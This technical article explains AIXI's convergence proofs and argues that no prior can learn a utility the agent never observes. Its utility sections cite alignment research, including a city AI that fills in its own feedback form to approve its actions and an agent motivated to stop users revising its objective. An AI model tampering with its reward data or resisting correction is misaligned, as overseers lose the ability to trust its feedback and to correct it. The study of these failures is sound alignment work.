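# Limits of universal induction when utility and dynamics are unobserved

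## How AIXI learns any computable environment

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction from data of unknown origin. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1964. To predict the next item in a sequence, it averages the predictions of all the computer programs that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended the theory from prediction to action by combining it with decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. The resulting agent, AIXI, starts with no knowledge of the world it acts in. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it picks the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. If some computer program can generate the world's responses, AIXI's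 predictions of what follows from its own actions converge to the truth.

That result requires the agent to observe, one step later, whatever it has just predicted. It does not carry over to an agent whose goal is a utility function it never observes, because many combinations of goal and world then predict the same observations, and no initial beliefs lead to the right combination in every case. The proof of the positive result is short and uses observation at one identifiable step.

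### Agents, percepts and rewards

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models an agent and its environment as systems that interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. The reward signal is that number as the agent observes it. The history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and it is all the evidence the agent has. A policy maps each possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. An environment maps each history and latest action to a probability for each possible next percept.

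A corridor of three cells shows how these fit together. The agent starts in the middle cell and can step left or right. Its observation is "bump" if a wall stops it and "clear" otherwise. Its reward is 1 if the step ends in the right-hand cell and 0 otherwise. An agent that steps left, then right, then right again produces this history: left, (clear, 0); right, (clear, 0); right, (clear, 1). The agent's position is part of the environment's hidden state and does not appear in any percept. A step left that yields (clear, 0) may have taken the agent from the middle cell to the left-hand cell or from the right-hand cell to the middle, and only the earlier history distinguishes the two cases. Two possible policies for this corridor are always stepping left, and stepping left until the agent bumps into the wall and then stepping right forever.

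Most reinforcement learning research assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on AIXI and related agents, drops that assumption. It allows the environment to hide its state, have infinitely many states, and contain traps the agent cannot escape.

A utility function is the true measure of how good states or courses of events are. Hutter observes that the designer of an intelligent system usually knows neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI reduces these two unknowns to one by making the reward part of the percept, which the environment produces. Since AIXI's goal is the sum of its future rewards, an agent that learns to predict its environment also learns to predict how well each course of action serves that goal. The theory does not address whether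 the reward matches what anybody really values. Leike writes that "where this reward signal originates does not concern us here", and gives the example of a robot whose reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

### Weighting programs by length

To learn an arbitrary environment, an agent needs a list of candidates that includes every plausible one. Solomonoff used computer programs as the candidates. A universal Turing machine is a fixed machine that can run any program, written as a string of 0s and 1s. An environment is computable if some program for this machine takes the actions as input and outputs the percepts or their probabilities.

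Each program p receives the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. This is the probability of writing p by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a three-bit program has weight 2⁻³, or 1/8. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) reaches the same weights by counting. It treats all strings of some large fixed length as equally likely and assumes that the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program. Of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, 128 begin with a given three-bit program and so behave exactly as it does, which is again 1/8. Short programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them. A ten-bit program has about a million times the weight of a thirty-bit program.

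The universal distribution, ξ, adds up the weights of all programs that fit the history:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that responds to the actions a₁…aₜ with the percepts e₁…eₜ.

The agent predicts the next percept using the programs that fit the history so far. The probability it assigns to a percept is the fraction of these programs' total weight that belongs to programs that output that percept next. A program that outputs a wrong percept is permanently excluded. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can add up to slightly less than one, but this doesn't affect the argument below.

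These programs are deterministic, but a second form of the same distribution admits environments that involve chance:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all computable environments ν.

Here ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is the probability of the percepts in environment ν given the actions, and w(ν) is the weight 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program for it, which gives a precise measure of simplicity. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, the two forms agree up to a constant factor, because uncertainty about which deterministic world one is in yields the same predictions as a world with chance in it. They also read the weights as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest one. Every computable environment has a weight above zero, but the weight falls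 as complexity rises. The proof of convergence requires only that the true environment have a positive weight, while the way weights fall with complexity determines how quickly learning goes.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI combines this distribution with exhaustive planning. Suppose that the agent plans as far as cycle m. In cycle t it takes the action

aₜ = argmax over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, … max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ, of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

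The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one possible future, the agent adds up the rewards from now until cycle m and multiplies the total by the weight that ξ gives to that future together with the history so far. It then works backwards through the cycles, summing over the percepts, which the environment determines, and maximizing over the actions, which the agent chooses. The maxima and sums alternate because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it. "Argmax" means the action that gives the maximum. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept, adds it to the history and repeats the calculation. Leike's version has no final cycle, and the agent discounts later rewards to keep the total finite.

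AIXI learns through changes in ξ as the history grows, and its formula contains no separate learning procedure. No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can even converge on AIXI's choices by revising its answer forever.

### Why the predictions converge

The proof uses logarithmic loss to measure prediction errors. If a predictor gives probability q to the percept that occurs, its loss is ln(1/q). The loss is zero when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A predictor that knew the true probability p would have a loss of ln(1/p), so the excess loss due to ignorance is ln(p/q). The relative entropy is the average of this excess when the percepts come from the true environment. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted and true probabilities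 are equal.

Call the true environment μ and its weight w. The universal distribution is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of those terms is w times the probability under μ. The sum is therefore at least as large as that one term:

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) ≥ w · μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ).

This property, called dominance, holds for every history of every length. Dividing both sides by w · ξ gives μ/ξ ≤ 1/w, so ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w). The relative entropy of the first n percepts taken together is the average of ln(μ/ξ), so it is also at most ln(1/w).

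It remains to divide that total among the cycles. The probability of a sequence of percepts is a product: the probability of the first percept, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Writing dₜ for the expected relative entropy of the prediction in cycle t, one gets

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ ln(1/w).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so it also bounds the total over the infinite future. An infinite series of non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if its terms tend to zero, so the expected excess loss per prediction tends to zero. The agent's actions do not affect this result, because the policy contributes the same factors to the probability of a history whether the percepts come from μ or from ξ, and these factors cancel in the ratio.

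Suppose that the shortest program for the true environment has 20 bits, so that w = 2⁻²⁰, a little less than one in a million. The total expected excess loss over all time is then at most ln(1/w) = 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9 nats. The expected excess loss can reach a tenth of a nat in at most 138 cycles, however long the agent lives, and its average over a million cycles is below 0.000014 nats per cycle. If the environment is deterministic, the agent's best guess is wrong at most 20 times, by a counting argument that Leike gives for sequence prediction. Each time the guess is wrong, the percept that occurs had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole sequence under ξ falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below 2⁻²⁰.

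The corridor example can be calculated in full if there are only three candidate environments. In the first, no cell gives a reward. In the second, the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and in the third, the left-hand cell does. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as if the first had a program one bit shorter than the others. The second is the true environment.

| Action | Percept | Probability the mixture gave it | Loss in nats | Weights afterwards (none / right / left pays) |
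|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | clear, 0 | 3/4 | 0.288 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| right | clear, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| right | clear, 1 | 1/3 | 1.099 | 0, 1, 0 |

The losses add up to ln 4 nats (about 1.386), which is the bound for a weight of 1/4, so the agent will make no further errors.

The bound limits the agent's total error, but not when the errors occur. An environment may follow simple rules for a million cycles and then change them. Its program must encode the time of the change, so the program is longer, the bound is larger, and part of the loss comes late. Leike describes the convergence as both fast and slow for similar reasons. The total number of errors is small, but for deterministic sequences the probability assigned to the correct symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function would.

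The argument also requires the true environment to be on the list. If it is missing, w is zero, ln(1/w) is infinite and there is no bound. This requirement is mild when the list contains all computable environments, and Leike points out that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. In some cases, prediction remains good even when the requirement fails. For example, a coin whose bias is an incomputable number is not on the list, but the universal distribution still predicts it well because computable biases come arbitrarily close to the true one.

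### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, so each universal machine defines its own universal distribution. For prediction, changing the machine raises the bound on total loss by at most a constant, which is the same for all environments and does not grow with the length of the history. Given machines U and V, a programmer can write an interpreter for U that runs any program for V. If the interpreter is c bits long, every environment that V can run with a program of ℓ bits has a program of at most ℓ + c bits on U. This is the invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory. Changing from V to U therefore reduces the weight of any environment by at most a factor of 2^c and raises the bound on total loss by at most c × 0.693 nats. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds at most 693 nats.

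This number can still be large, and Leike notes that its size rules out any guarantee over a finite time that holds for every universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine leads to the prediction of that continuation. They propose putting background knowledge before the data. An agent that begins with a large body of scientific knowledge already has a long history, so the choice of machine makes little difference to what it predicts next.

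The theorem concerns prediction. When an agent chooses its own actions, a poor choice of universal machine can permanently harm its performance, because under some priors AIXI avoids ever gathering the evidence that would correct them.

### Actions the agent never takes

The expected loss in the proof is an average over the histories that a particular policy produces in the true environment, so the proof shows that predictions of percepts converge only along those histories. Leike proves the corresponding result for rewards. If the value of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from it, then the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. There is no such result for policies it does not follow.

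A change to the corridor shows the gap. Every step that ends in the left-hand cell now gives a guaranteed reward of 1/2, and the agent starts in that cell. As after the first step in the table, it assigns probability 1/3 to an environment in which the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and probability 2/3 to one in which that cell gives nothing. Each reward counts for 0.8 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. If the agent keeps pressing against the left-hand wall, its discounted total is 2.5. If it crosses the corridor, the total is 4 when the right-hand cell gives the reward, and 1.28 when it does not and the agent has to walk back. The probability-weighted average for crossing is about 2.19, which is less than 2.5, so the agent stays in the left-hand cell for ever. It predicts every percept correctly, but its probability that the right-hand cell gives a reward remains at 1/3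 even if the cell does give one.

A more patient agent would find out, because with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8, crossing is worth about 5.4 and staying is worth 5. Other agents explore more than AIXI does. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proves that the value this agent achieves converges to that of the best policy. The agent in the corridor could thus end its ignorance by taking two steps to the right.

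### What the agent must observe

The last condition of the proof is that the agent has observed every earlier percept before it predicts the next one. The chain of conditional probabilities assumes this, because the prediction in cycle t is conditioned on e₁ to eₜ₋₁. Hutter likewise sets up induction as the task of predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols already observed. The observed percepts are the evidence that removes weight from false programs. The bound also controls only the prediction of these percepts, because only their probabilities occur in the ratio μ/ξ.

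The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent will identify the true environment. If two programs give the same percepts in response to every sequence of actions, both remain in the sum, and the ratio of their weights never changes. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as harmless, even an advantage. They argue that a decision-maker needs good predictions and can make them without first determining which model is correct. Hutter also prefers to skip learning a model, because this avoids questions such as how to separate noise from useful data.

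Everything AIXI pursues is in its percepts, so learning to predict them includes learning to predict reward. AIXI predicts its reward in every cycle and then immediately receives it. A program that gets the reward wrong loses weight at once, just as one that gets the camera image wrong does. Two programs that never differ in any percept never differ in reward either, so AIXI loses no reward by confusing them. If an agent's goal were some quantity outside its percepts, dominance would still hold and the bound of 13.9 nats would still apply to its percept predictions, but neither would limit its errors about the goal.

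## The case that no prior can learn an unobserved utility

AIXI can learn its goal because the reward it pursues is part of every percept. Often, though, nobody can put the goal into the data. The technical report *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a city that hands its water, electricity, traffic and public funding to an AI system, which learns the residents' preferences from a web form. The system discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it approves all of its own actions. A long run of approving entries could mean that the residents are content, or that the system wrote the entries. The residents' utility function never appears in the form. To serve them, an agent must learn both that function and the process that turns it into data, but it observes only the combined result.

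### Utility-dynamics pairs

In the 2018 report, the true utility function is the human designer's and assigns a number to every possible sequence of hidden states. The examples below use the simpler case in which each state s has a utility u(s).

Dynamics are the rules for how actions change the hidden state and how that state produces percepts. They include the reward channel, which turns true utility into the reward signal the agent observes. The channel may be a person pressing a button, a web form or a piece of software, and it may or may not report utility accurately. A utility-dynamics pair (u, δ), made up of one utility function u and one set of dynamics δ, is a complete hypothesis because it specifies both what happens and how good it is.

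Every pair gives a probability to the percepts that follow a given series of actions:

P(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ; u, δ).

An agent can compare its experience with the probability that a pair, consisting of dynamics and a utility function, gives each history under a policy. The utility function affects this probability only through percepts that depend on utility, such as the reward signal. Two pairs are observationally equivalent if they give every possible history the same probability under every policy. A quantity is identifiable if any two equivalent pairs give it the same value, so that data could in principle reveal it.

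Some differences between utility functions don't matter. If one function is twice another plus three, both rank all policies in the same order. Everitt and Hutter remove such differences by rescaling utility functions to a common mean and spread before comparing them. The problem is equivalent pairs whose utility functions rank policies differently.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

The three-cell corridor provides an example if its reward is changed to +1 for a step that ends in the right-hand cell and −1 for a step that ends anywhere else. The example uses two pairs with the same walls, cells and effects of each step.

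In the faithful pair, the right-hand cell has utility +1, the other cells have utility −1, and the reward channel reports the utility unchanged. In the reversed pair, the right-hand cell has utility −1, the other cells have utility +1, and the channel reports the utility with its sign reversed.

Suppose the agent's prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the faithful pair, as they would be if the reversed pair's program were three bits longer. The agent starts in the middle cell and steps left, then right, then right again.

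| Action | Percept | Utility, faithful pair | Utility, reversed pair | Probability of the percept under each pair | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | clear, −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 1 |
| right | clear, −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 1 |
| right | clear, +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 1 |

The two pairs differ in the utility they assign to every step but make the same prediction for every percept, so the odds between them are still 8 to 1 after a million rewards.

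The same construction works for any pair whose reward depends on utility alone. If we replace u with −u, and the channel with one that reverses the sign of its input before acting as the old channel did, the two reversals cancel and the rewards stay the same. This also holds for noisy channels. If the old channel garbled one reward in ten at random, the new one does too, with the same probabilities in every state.

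The dynamics may produce the reward number directly from the hidden state, which removes every constraint on utility. One can combine any utility function with a channel that reports +1 whenever the agent is in the right-hand cell and −1 otherwise. For example, the utility function could assign 5 to the middle cell and 0 to the others. The resulting pair is equivalent to both pairs in the table. If the original dynamics and the new utility function are computable, so is the new pair, because its program only needs to contain a program for each. The new pair is then on the list of computable hypotheses and has a positive weight. In the class of all computable pairs, a history of percepts is therefore compatible with every computable utility function.

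Everitt and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about systems that learn what people want from a reward signal alone. They write that when the data is just a number, the learner has essentially no chance of telling a good situation from a bad one that looks good because the data is corrupt, since both hypotheses may predict the same observed reward. They base this on theorems about corrupted reward signals that Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017.

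### Why no learner succeeds in both worlds

The following derivation is elementary and uses only Bayes's rule. Call two hypotheses h and h′. After any history, the odds between them are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that history:

w(h | history) / w(h′ | history) = [w(h) / w(h′)] × [P(history | h) / P(history | h′)].

The policy's factors cancel, as before. If h and h′ are equivalent, the last ratio is 1 for every history that can occur, so the odds never change.

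Exploration cannot help, because the hypotheses are equivalent under every policy. The agent that stayed at the left-hand wall could have resolved its uncertainty by taking two steps, but an agent unsure whether its rewards are faithful or reversed can visit every cell a thousand times, in any order, and learn nothing about which is true.

A different prior sets different odds, but those odds also stay fixed. If a designer gives the faithful pair all the weight, the agent is right from the start when the channel is faithful and wrong forever when it is reversed. With even odds, the agent remains undecided in both worlds.

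No other learning method can do better than Bayesian updating here, and the proof is again elementary. Let h and h′ be equivalent pairs with different utility functions u and u′. A learner is any rule that takes the history and returns an estimate of the utility function and the next action. The rule may be randomized and need not be computable.

If this learner runs once in a world where h is true and once in a world where h′ is true, its first action has the same probabilities in both, because it has observed nothing yet. Given that action, the first percept also has the same probabilities in both, because the pairs are equivalent. The second action depends only on what came before, so its probabilities match too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Every possible history of actions and percepts is therefore equally probable in both worlds.

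Let A be the set of infinite records on which the estimates converge to u, and let B be the set on which they converge to u′. A sequence of estimates cannot have two different limits, so A and B do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. If the learner is certain to find u when h holds, A has probability 1. B then has probability 0, so the learner is certain to fail when h′ holds.

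The same reasoning bounds the learner's expected errors at each step. Suppose that after t steps the learner assigns probability q to u, and define its error as the total probability it assigns to utilities other than the true one. The error is 1 − q if h is true and at least q if h′ is true. Because histories have the same distribution in both worlds, q has the same expected value in both. The two expected errors therefore add up to at least 1 at every step. They are 1/9 and 8/9 for the agent with odds of 8 to 1, and 1/2 and 1/2 for one that guesses by tossing a coin.

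A universal learning distribution for utility would be a single prior whose beliefs about the utility function converge to the truth for every hypothesis in a very broad class. No such prior exists if the class contains two equivalent pairs with different utility functions. The class of all computable pairs is an extreme case, because for each pair in it and every other computable utility function, the class contains an equivalent pair with that utility function.

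Everitt and Hutter come close to this conclusion in the 2018 report but don't draw it for all priors. Their agent has a prior ξ over a class of environments, and they mention the class of all computable environments as one option. They hold that a reward signal alone leaves corrupt and truly valuable explanations empirically indistinguishable. They call it an important open question how to guarantee correct learning from richer data for some concrete choice of ξ. The short proof above extends the conclusion to every prior, universal or not, without using any of their theorems.

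Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to derive another limit on universal learning. For any computable prediction rule, one can compute a sequence that contradicts every prediction the rule makes. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach cannot escape this argument. Putnam's limit concerns the prediction of data, and it arises because the learner and the sequence are both computable. The limit on learning utility would remain even for a learner with unlimited computing power that predicted every percept correctly.

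### What a mixture over all pairs can still learn

None of this prevents anyone from writing down a universal distribution over pairs. It has the same form as the earlier mixture over environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(u, δ) · P(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ; u, δ), summed over all computable pairs.

The distribution exists and gives every computable pair a positive weight, so the earlier bound of ln(1/w) still applies to its percept predictions, where w is now the weight of the true pair. An agent with this prior can learn when the lights go out, how a lock works and what reward number follows each action.

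Grouping equivalent pairs gives a tighter bound. For predicting percepts, each group acts as a single environment whose weight is the sum of its members' weights. If the true pair's group has weight W, the total loss is at most ln(1/W), which is smaller than ln(1/w) when the group contains any other pair. Evidence shifts weight between groups, but the relative weights within a group stay as the prior set them.

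Adding a third pair to the corridor shows both effects. In this pair the left-hand cell has a utility of +1, the other cells have −1, and the channel is faithful. The prior weights are 8/16 for the faithful pair of the table, 1/16 for the reversed pair and 7/16 for the new one. The agent steps left and receives −1. The new pair predicted +1, so its weight drops to zero, and the other two share the whole weight, still in the ratio 8 to 1. The agent gave the percept a probability of 9/16, so its loss was ln(16/9), or about 0.575 nats, which is exactly the bound for the surviving group. The agent will predict every later percept correctly but will learn nothing more about utility, having ruled out only the combination of a faithful channel and a left-hand cell that is the one good cell.

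The probability that a Bayesian agent gives to any fixed hypothesis about utility converges with probability one in the true world, because under the agent's own mixture this probability is bounded and its expected next value always equals its present value. The agent can still remain permanently divided between two hypotheses, for example with probability 8/9 on one and 1/9 on the other, and the more probable one can be false.

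Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that acts on such beliefs. Their integrated Bayesian reward predictor scores a possible future by averaging over candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability given the history:

score(future) = Σ ξ(R | history and future) · R(future), summed over the candidate reward functions R.

For the corridor agent with odds of 8 to 1, a step into the right-hand cell scores 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × (−1) = 7/9. This score is the same in the faithful and reversed worlds, and it doesn't change from the first day to the last.

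Everitt and Hutter show that this design gives the agent no direct incentive to corrupt the data it learns from, whereas a separate, more naive reward predictor might create one. The reason is that a Bayesian agent cannot expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it already knows, since it would have shifted them already. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent may still prefer histories that look good according to corrupt data. It can also be unable to tell whether its data is deceptive.

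### Why the loss no longer has a finite total

The earlier proof divided a fixed total loss, ln(1/w), among infinitely many predictions. An elementary derivation shows where the proof fails when applied to utility.

Let xₜ be the true utility in cycle t. The agent tries to predict it from the percepts e₁ to eₜ and its own actions, which the formulas below leave out. Each pair gives a probability to percepts and utilities taken together, so the mixture does too, and dominance holds for the combination:

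ξ(e₁…eₜ, xₜ) ≥ w · μ(e₁…eₜ, xₜ),

where μ is the distribution under the true pair. As before, the average of ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w). That average splits into a part for the percepts and a part for the utility given the percepts. Neither part can be negative, so the part for the utility is at most ln(1/w) on its own. Writing gₜ for this expected excess loss about utility in cycle t, one gets

gₜ ≤ ln(1/w) for every t.

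For percepts, the chain of conditional probabilities gave the losses of all cycles a common total. For utilities, the corresponding chain contains the probability of xₜ given the percepts and also given x₁ to xₜ₋₁, which the agent has never observed. Its actual predictions are not the factors in that chain, so their losses do not share a common total. The argument yields only

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≤ n × ln(1/w),

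and the right-hand side grows without limit.

The corridor example reaches this weaker bound. With weights of 8/9 and 1/9, the agent's loss on utility in each cycle is ln(9/8) if the faithful pair is true and ln 9 if the reversed pair is true. The table compares this agent with one that sees each step's utility right after predicting it.

| True pair | Loss in the first cycle, in nats | Total after a million cycles, utility never observed | Total after a million cycles, utility observed after each prediction |
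|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | 0.118 | 117,783 | 0.118 |
| reversed | 2.197 | 2,197,225 | 2.197 |

A single observation of the true utility would be enough to exclude one of the two pairs. Without it, the agent repeats the same error a million times. A positive prior weight w still keeps the expected loss in any one cycle below ln(1/w), but it no longer drives the loss to zero.

### Three kinds of ignorance

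Whether an agent can learn its goal depends on which parts of the true pair it knows at the start.

AIXI does not know the dynamics, but its goal is to maximize the reward signal. The faithful and reversed pairs predict the same rewards, so they do not disagree about this goal, and a reward-maximizing agent goes to the right-hand cell under either. The convergence result of the last section therefore covers everything AIXI tries to maximize.

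An agent may instead know the dynamics, including the reward channel, but not the utility function. Suppose it knows that the channel reverses each reward with probability 0.1, and it starts with even odds on whether the right-hand cell has a utility of +1 or −1. A reward of +1 in that cell has probability 0.9 if the utility is +1 and 0.1 if it is −1, so it multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 9. A reward of −1 divides them by 9. After ten visits that bring nine rewards of +1 and one of −1, the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

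The agent learns faster when the channel is more informative. If the channel reverses 40 per cent of rewards, each reward changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and reaching similar odds takes about 217 visits on average. If it reverses half of them, both hypotheses predict the same rewards and the agent learns nothing. The agent also learns nothing about a cell it never enters, unless its prior connects that cell's utility with the utility of others. It must also be able to tell which cell it is in, as it can in the corridor by counting its steps. So the agent can learn the utility function at the states it can recognize and keeps visiting.

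In the remaining case, the agent knows neither the utility nor the fraction of rewards that the channel reverses, only that this fraction is fixed. After many visits to the right-hand cell, 90 per cent of the rewards it has received there are +1. Either the cell has a utility of +1 and the channel reverses a tenth of the rewards, or it has a utility of −1 and the channel reverses nine tenths. With more visits, the agent can determine the 90 per cent figure to any precision, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations, so its belief about the sign of the utility still depends on its prior.

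| What the agent does not know | What it pursues | Evidence about its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dynamics | the reward signal | each reward, just after predicting it | total excess loss is at most ln(1/w), so AIXI's predictions of its reward converge |
| utility function, with an informative channel that it knows | true utility | rewards in the states it visits | beliefs converge to the truth at states it recognizes and keeps visiting |
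| utility function and channel | true utility | rewards that fit every utility function | odds between equivalent pairs never change |

### The designer has to supply the likelihood

Whether the agent can learn the utility depends on whether it knows the channel, the rule that links utility to the data it observes. Statisticians call the corresponding part of a model the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. An obvious suggestion is that the agent should learn this rule as well.

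Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which replaced the 2018 report, explain why an agent cannot learn an unobserved utility from a prior and data alone. In the ordinary case, neither the effects of actions nor the rewards of states are known in advance. The designer provides a prior for each, and the agent learns both from its history because it observes the rewards. In what they call direct learning, the agent pursues the reward function the user intends and treats everything the user provides, such as demonstrations, spoken instructions or comparisons between courses of action, as evidence about it. The intended reward function and its rewards never appear in the data, so they argue that the likelihood linking the evidence to that function "cannot be learned from data within the model" and that the designer must specify it.

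Learning an unobserved utility is like calibrating a thermometer, which requires knowing the temperature by other means on some occasions. An agent that has only the readings can discover any pattern in them and still not know whether higher readings mean higher or lower temperatures.

A Bayesian designer can give the agent a prior over many possible channels instead of a single likelihood, but that prior is still the designer's specification. The agent then has exactly the mixture over utility-dynamics pairs described above. Experience removes the channels that fit the data under no candidate utility function, but it does not change the odds between equivalent pairs.

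The specification can be quite weak. In the corridor with an unknown fraction of reversed rewards, assuming that the fraction is below one half is enough. If 90 per cent of the rewards it receives are +1, the agent then infers that the cell's utility is +1 and that the channel reverses a tenth of the rewards. It has learned both unknowns from data, but only the assumption rules out the equivalent pair, a utility of −1 with nine tenths of the rewards reversed, and the agent could not have discovered from any reward that the assumption was false.

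A designer's wrong assumption can leave the agent worse off than ignorance would. Suppose the designer tells the agent that the channel reverses a tenth of the rewards when it really reverses nine tenths. The right-hand cell has a utility of −1, and nine of the first ten rewards there are +1. The agent's odds are now 43 million to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and further data makes them more extreme. Everitt and Hutter warn in general terms that with a misspecified likelihood, even a perfectly Bayesian system may become overconfident in an incorrect reward function. The agent with fixed odds of 8 to 1 at least still allows that it may be wrong.

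Such an agent may also fail to respond to correction. It does not learn from feedback that its likelihood classes as uninformative, which is a serious fault unless the feedback really is worthless. Everitt and Hutter propose making the likelihood open to revision and designing the agent to be indifferent to such revisions, so that it does not resist them. They caution that if the likelihood cannot be revised, the agent may have an incentive to prevent its user from updating its objective. Their proposal relies on people to understand the feedback channel and notice, from outside the model, that the likelihood is wrong.

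Specifying a likelihood is also difficult in practice. One proposal that Everitt and Hutter mention derives the likelihood from the assumption that the user pursues the intended task more or less rationally. They object that the proposal does not cover data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted message need not resemble anything a rational user would send.

They also describe a design that needs no likelihood. Its target is the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. To estimate this, the agent has to learn how feedback arises and then calculate what it would have been under the safe policy. It can do this if the mechanisms behind the feedback are learnable and work the same way under both policies. The design avoids the need for a likelihood by changing what the agent has to learn. The agent can observe feedback,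 so evidence can bear on its predictions about it. But a faithful user and a user whose every report is reversed would still give this agent the same target.

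## The case that no such learner is needed

The impossibility proof concerns an agent that pursues a utility it never observes, and designers don't have to build one. Hutter's AIXI pursues the reward it observes. A designer can also define utility as a function of the agent's history, which the agent can evaluate because it has that history. Under either design, the agent is uncertain only about its environment, and universal induction can deal with that kind of uncertainty.

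### The reward as the goal

AIXI's goal is the reward itself, so it does not need to know whether the faithful or the reversed pair from the last section is true. Defenders of this choice can add that rewards are general enough to express any goal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that a goal that depends only on percepts never needs reinterpreting, because the percept sequences an agent could receive stay the same even if it replaces its whole theory of the world.

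de Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because the builders of an agent care about what it changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds that a reward which accurately tells the agent what it should be doing already amounts to significant knowledge about the environment. Neither objection finds an error in AIXI's learning. Both concern the person who sets up the reward channel and who has to make sure, without AIXI's help, that the reward tracks what matters.

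Some recent descriptions of AIXI can be misread as saying that it learns a hidden goal. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the agent does not know the true reward function, and that it treats all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses and updates their probabilities from its observations. Their definitions show that this claim is about observed reward, so it does not conflict with the last section's proof, which concerns hidden utility. Their reward function assigns a number to each combination of an action and a change in the environment's state, the agent receives a reward signal at every step, and AIXI maximizes the expected total reward. They say that the signal gives "partial information about the task", which fits this reading, since a single reward reveals the function's value for only one transition and, in the corridor, a reward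 in the right-hand cell gives no information about the left-hand cell.

Two accounts from 2025 avoid the ambiguity by referring only to environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) keeps the original definitions of AIXI's percepts and goal, with a universal mixture over environments that produce both observations and rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also describes AIXI as a Bayesian agent with a universal mixture over a very broad class of environments. The reward function that Genewein and colleagues describe is one component of such an environment. All three accounts therefore describe the same agent, whose uncertainty about rewards is uncertainty about its own future percepts.

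### Utility functions over histories

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, defends AIXI in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* but calls its pursuit of reward "a product of its time". Wyeth and Hutter's work on value under ignorance replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each entire history of actions and percepts. The agent knows this function from the start and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal distribution.

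AIXI's discounted reward sum is one utility function over histories, but the percepts need not contain a reward. A designer could have the corridor agent value hearing "bump", with later bumps counting for less, and the environment would then produce only observations. Everything that affects this utility eventually appears in the history, so an agent that predicts its percepts well can also predict how well its current policy will serve the goal.

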